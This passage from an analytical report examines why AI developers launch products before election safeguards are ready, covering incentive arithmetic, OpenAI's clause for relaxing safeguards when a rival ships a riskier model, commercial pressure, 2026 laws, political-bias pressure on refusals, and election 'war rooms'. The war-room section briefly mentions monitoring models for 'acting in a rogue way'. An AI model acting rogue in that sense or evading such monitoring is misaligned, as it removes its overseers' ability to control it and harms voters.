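where s is the share of the harm that it bears, H is the expected harm that waiting prevents and C is what waiting costs the developer. In this example, s would have to be more than two thirds.

A rival's launch changes both H and C. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million is business lost to competitors, and the other $500,000 is the cost of receiving income a week late. If a rival launches a similar product that week, the developer might lose another $1.5 million in business by waiting. Some forgers would also use the rival's tool, so waiting might prevent only $1 million in harm.

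| Situation | Cost of waiting | Harm the developer would pay for | What it gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rival | $2 million | 10% of $3 million = $0.3 million | Launching |
| A rival launches that week | $3.5 million | 10% of $1 million = $0.1 million | Launching |
| Courts make it pay for 80% of the harm | $2 million | 80% of $3 million = $2.4 million | Waiting |
| A rule tells every developer to wait | $0.5 million | 10% of $3 million = $0.3 million | Launching, unless the penalty exceeds $0.2 million |
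| The same rule, with liability for 20% | $0.5 million | 20% of $3 million = $0.6 million | Waiting |

A shared rule helps because no developer loses customers by obeying it. Customers who switch developers aren't a loss to the public, since one company's loss is another's gain. With the rule in place, the share of harm that a developer must bear before it prefers to wait falls from 67% to 17%. But in this example, each developer would still save $200,000 by breaking the rule, and more if its rivals obeyed, so the rule needs a penalty.

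The row with 80% liability is unrealistic for election fakes, because a voter deceived by a forged picture would struggle to win any damages. A shared rule with a modest penalty looks more achievable.

### Rivals and the competitor clause

According to City AM, OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI when it shortened its tests, and TechBriefly also names the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" when it gave up its promise to pause. These accounts suggest that rivals probably affect release dates in general, but they are weaker evidence about any one launch. The industry has several releases a month, so almost every launch closely follows another company's.

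Rivals also affect how strict the safeguards have to be, and here the evidence is in writing. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
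- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a novice can get the same dangerous help from another company's chatbot, OpenAI's filter stops few attackers and still inconveniences biologists. The conditions are also stricter than a company would need if it only wanted an excuse, since a public announcement invites criticism.

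OpenAI could meet the third condition with safeguards only slightly more protective than a careless rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 100 on some scale and the rival launched with 60, OpenAI could drop to 61 and still be more protective. If every other careful company had the same clause, they could all drop to 61 too, and the least careful developer would have set the standard for the industry. Only the first condition prevents this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

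Rivals' releases can also influence a decision without any announcement. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. If the group thinks this risk is already high, it could accept a weaker safeguard during its normal review. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the group gives to the baseline risk.

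The clause doesn't apply to fake ballot photographs. OpenAI has no capability threshold for them, so it has no requirement that it could relax in response to a rival's poor safeguards.

### Commercial targets

Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, days after the GPT-4o launch, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who also left that year, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Both were in a position to know, and their complaints agree with the other accounts of fixed dates. It is unclear from either remark why OpenAI chose its dates. A company may choose a date because investors expect growth, because a competitor is about to launch or because it has scheduled an event to announce the product.

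On September 29, 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His remark suggests he thought a stock market listing could make it harder to delay a product for safety. Private investors will also expect a return, so the postponement removes only some of the pressure to release products.

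### Technical readiness

Companies sometimes wait because a safeguard isn't ready. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company admitted that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also held back GPT-6.1, according to 杨's summary.

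OpenAI's decision to stop training is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because a company that cared only about its release schedule would have continued. But before the break-in, executives had told worried employees to keep to the schedule. They accepted the delay only afterwards, when the whole industry was watching. In the example's terms, the incident probably raised s, the share of future harm that OpenAI expected to bear.

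Delays for election risks are much rarer, but they have happened. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a tool that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, and withheld it from the public, partly because of the risks in an election year. ElevenLabs was already selling a similar service, so a rival's launch does not always lead a developer to release its own product. Voice cloning was a side product for OpenAI, which may have made the decision easier. The company had more to lose by delaying an image generator for ChatGPT.

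### Public criticism

Public criticism has the clearest effect on when developers add a missing safeguard. ElevenLabs, OpenAI and xAI all acted within days or weeks of public complaints. Each already knew about the risk, so the complaints must have changed their priorities more than their knowledge.

Researchers' reports seem to prompt safeguards less effectively than scandals do. Of the companies that the Brennan Center warned about election fakes, only OpenAI clearly improved. The warning may have prompted OpenAI's cartoon rule, but the timing also fits the possibility that OpenAI had already planned the rule for the election.

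A scandal needs a victim the public recognises. Bernice King could complain on behalf of her father, and the women whose pictures Grok altered could complain for themselves. A fake photograph of an anonymous person at a ballot box has no particular victim, which may be part of the reason five of the six companies felt able to leave the problem unaddressed.

Many people worry about AI in general, but this gives companies little guidance about any one safeguard. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

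### What the law requires before release

| Measure | Status | Must a developer act before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Yes. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, but needs no official approval to launch |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding since January 2026 | Yes. It must publish a report on a new frontier model by launch day |
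| California's AI Transparency Act | Binding since August 2026 | In practice, yes. Provenance data and a detection tool must work once the product is available |
| Federal executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary, June 2026 | No. It invites developers to give the government early access |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | No |

None of the binding laws sets a minimum testing time, so a developer could comply after a week of tests. The two laws on frontier models mainly affect what a company must document. In response to them, OpenAI (2026) put manipulation back on its list of risks, but examples of either law delaying a launch are harder to find.

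California's AI Transparency Act has the most direct effect on election fakes, because it requires a specific safeguard by a set date. Companies must mark images but do not have to refuse requests for them, so a forger can still get a fake picture of ballot fraud from a product that fully complies.

The federal executive order shows how much companies care about delaying a release by a few weeks. Newsday (2026) reports that President Trump signed it less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy that he feared could weaken America's technological lead. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows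 up to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as focused on cybersecurity, so it would do little to delay an image generator.

Even a voluntary review could lengthen testing, since 30 days is far more than the "just days" OpenAI's testers described in 2025. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether testing gets longer. In September, a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

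In that month's one-page White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. They also promised to work to stop their tools from breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it showed the companies were taking responsibility.

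In the incentive example, such an accord is a shared rule with no penalty, so each company would still gain by breaking it. The accord could work if auditors publish embarrassing findings, because bad publicity is a kind of penalty. But neither Basu nor The Straits Times reports a waiting period, and the Munich accord of 2024 is a discouraging precedent for voluntary promises about elections.

The federal government has made the future of state AI laws less certain. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* explains that an executive order of December 2025 created a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 solely to fight such laws in court. A company deciding whether to spend six months preparing for a state law now has to guess whether the law will survive. Some will probably wait, which makes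 late compliance more likely.

### Accusations of political bias

Election safeguards can also cause political trouble for AI companies. Bernard notes that these companies face accusations from the right of building models biased against conservatives. He recalls that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife made a politically neutral donation to support election infrastructure in 2020, and that Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it. Executives who remember this might reasonably prefer safeguards that go unnoticed.

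A rule that treats both parties alike can still affect them unequally. If supporters of one party make 800 requests for pictures of ballot fraud and supporters of the other make 200, a filter that blocks 90% of both would refuse 720 requests from the first group and 180 from the second. The first group could truthfully complain that the tool had refused four times as many of its requests.

The companies' own measures of bias add to this pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model. This is reasonable for ordinary conversation, and refusing to forge evidence is different from refusing to discuss a topic. But the simplest election safeguard is to refuse anything political, and a company that does so will score worse on its own test. Google has also moved away from blanket refusals. When Bernard checked in June, ordinary Google searches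 still left out AI answers on elections, but Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode now gave them.

Politicians also push for safeguards. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content, as he had before the 2024 elections. By June, xAI still had no clear election policy.

Politics therefore probably influences which safeguards companies choose, but there is no evidence that it has delayed one. No company has admitted to holding back an election filter for fear of a political attack, though a company that had would be unlikely to announce it.

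### Monitoring centres in the last week

On October 28, 2026, six days before the midterms, OpenAI announced a "war room" to watch how people used its products during the election. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that it was also meant to stop the company's models from acting in a rogue way. The Election Operations Center, as OpenAI called it, would stay open until officials had counted every vote, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said it built on "yearslong work" and brought OpenAI's teams together to respond quickly.

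Anthropic also opened an election war room. Its war room and OpenAI's were the companies' first, according to 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*. Facebook had run one before the 2018 midterms, and Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the idea "an old playbook".

Opening the centre late is easier to defend than adding a filter late. A filter costs little more to run for six months than for a week, but a centre needs staff every day. Most false claims about voting also spread around election day. OpenAI was already monitoring accounts before the centre opened, and had reported the Iranian operation with the invented reporters.

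However, people in some states had already been voting for more than a month. A small team that started in spring and grew in October would have met most of Protect Democracy's 2024 request for early staffing without the cost of a full centre. It could also have tested the cartoon rule before early voting began.
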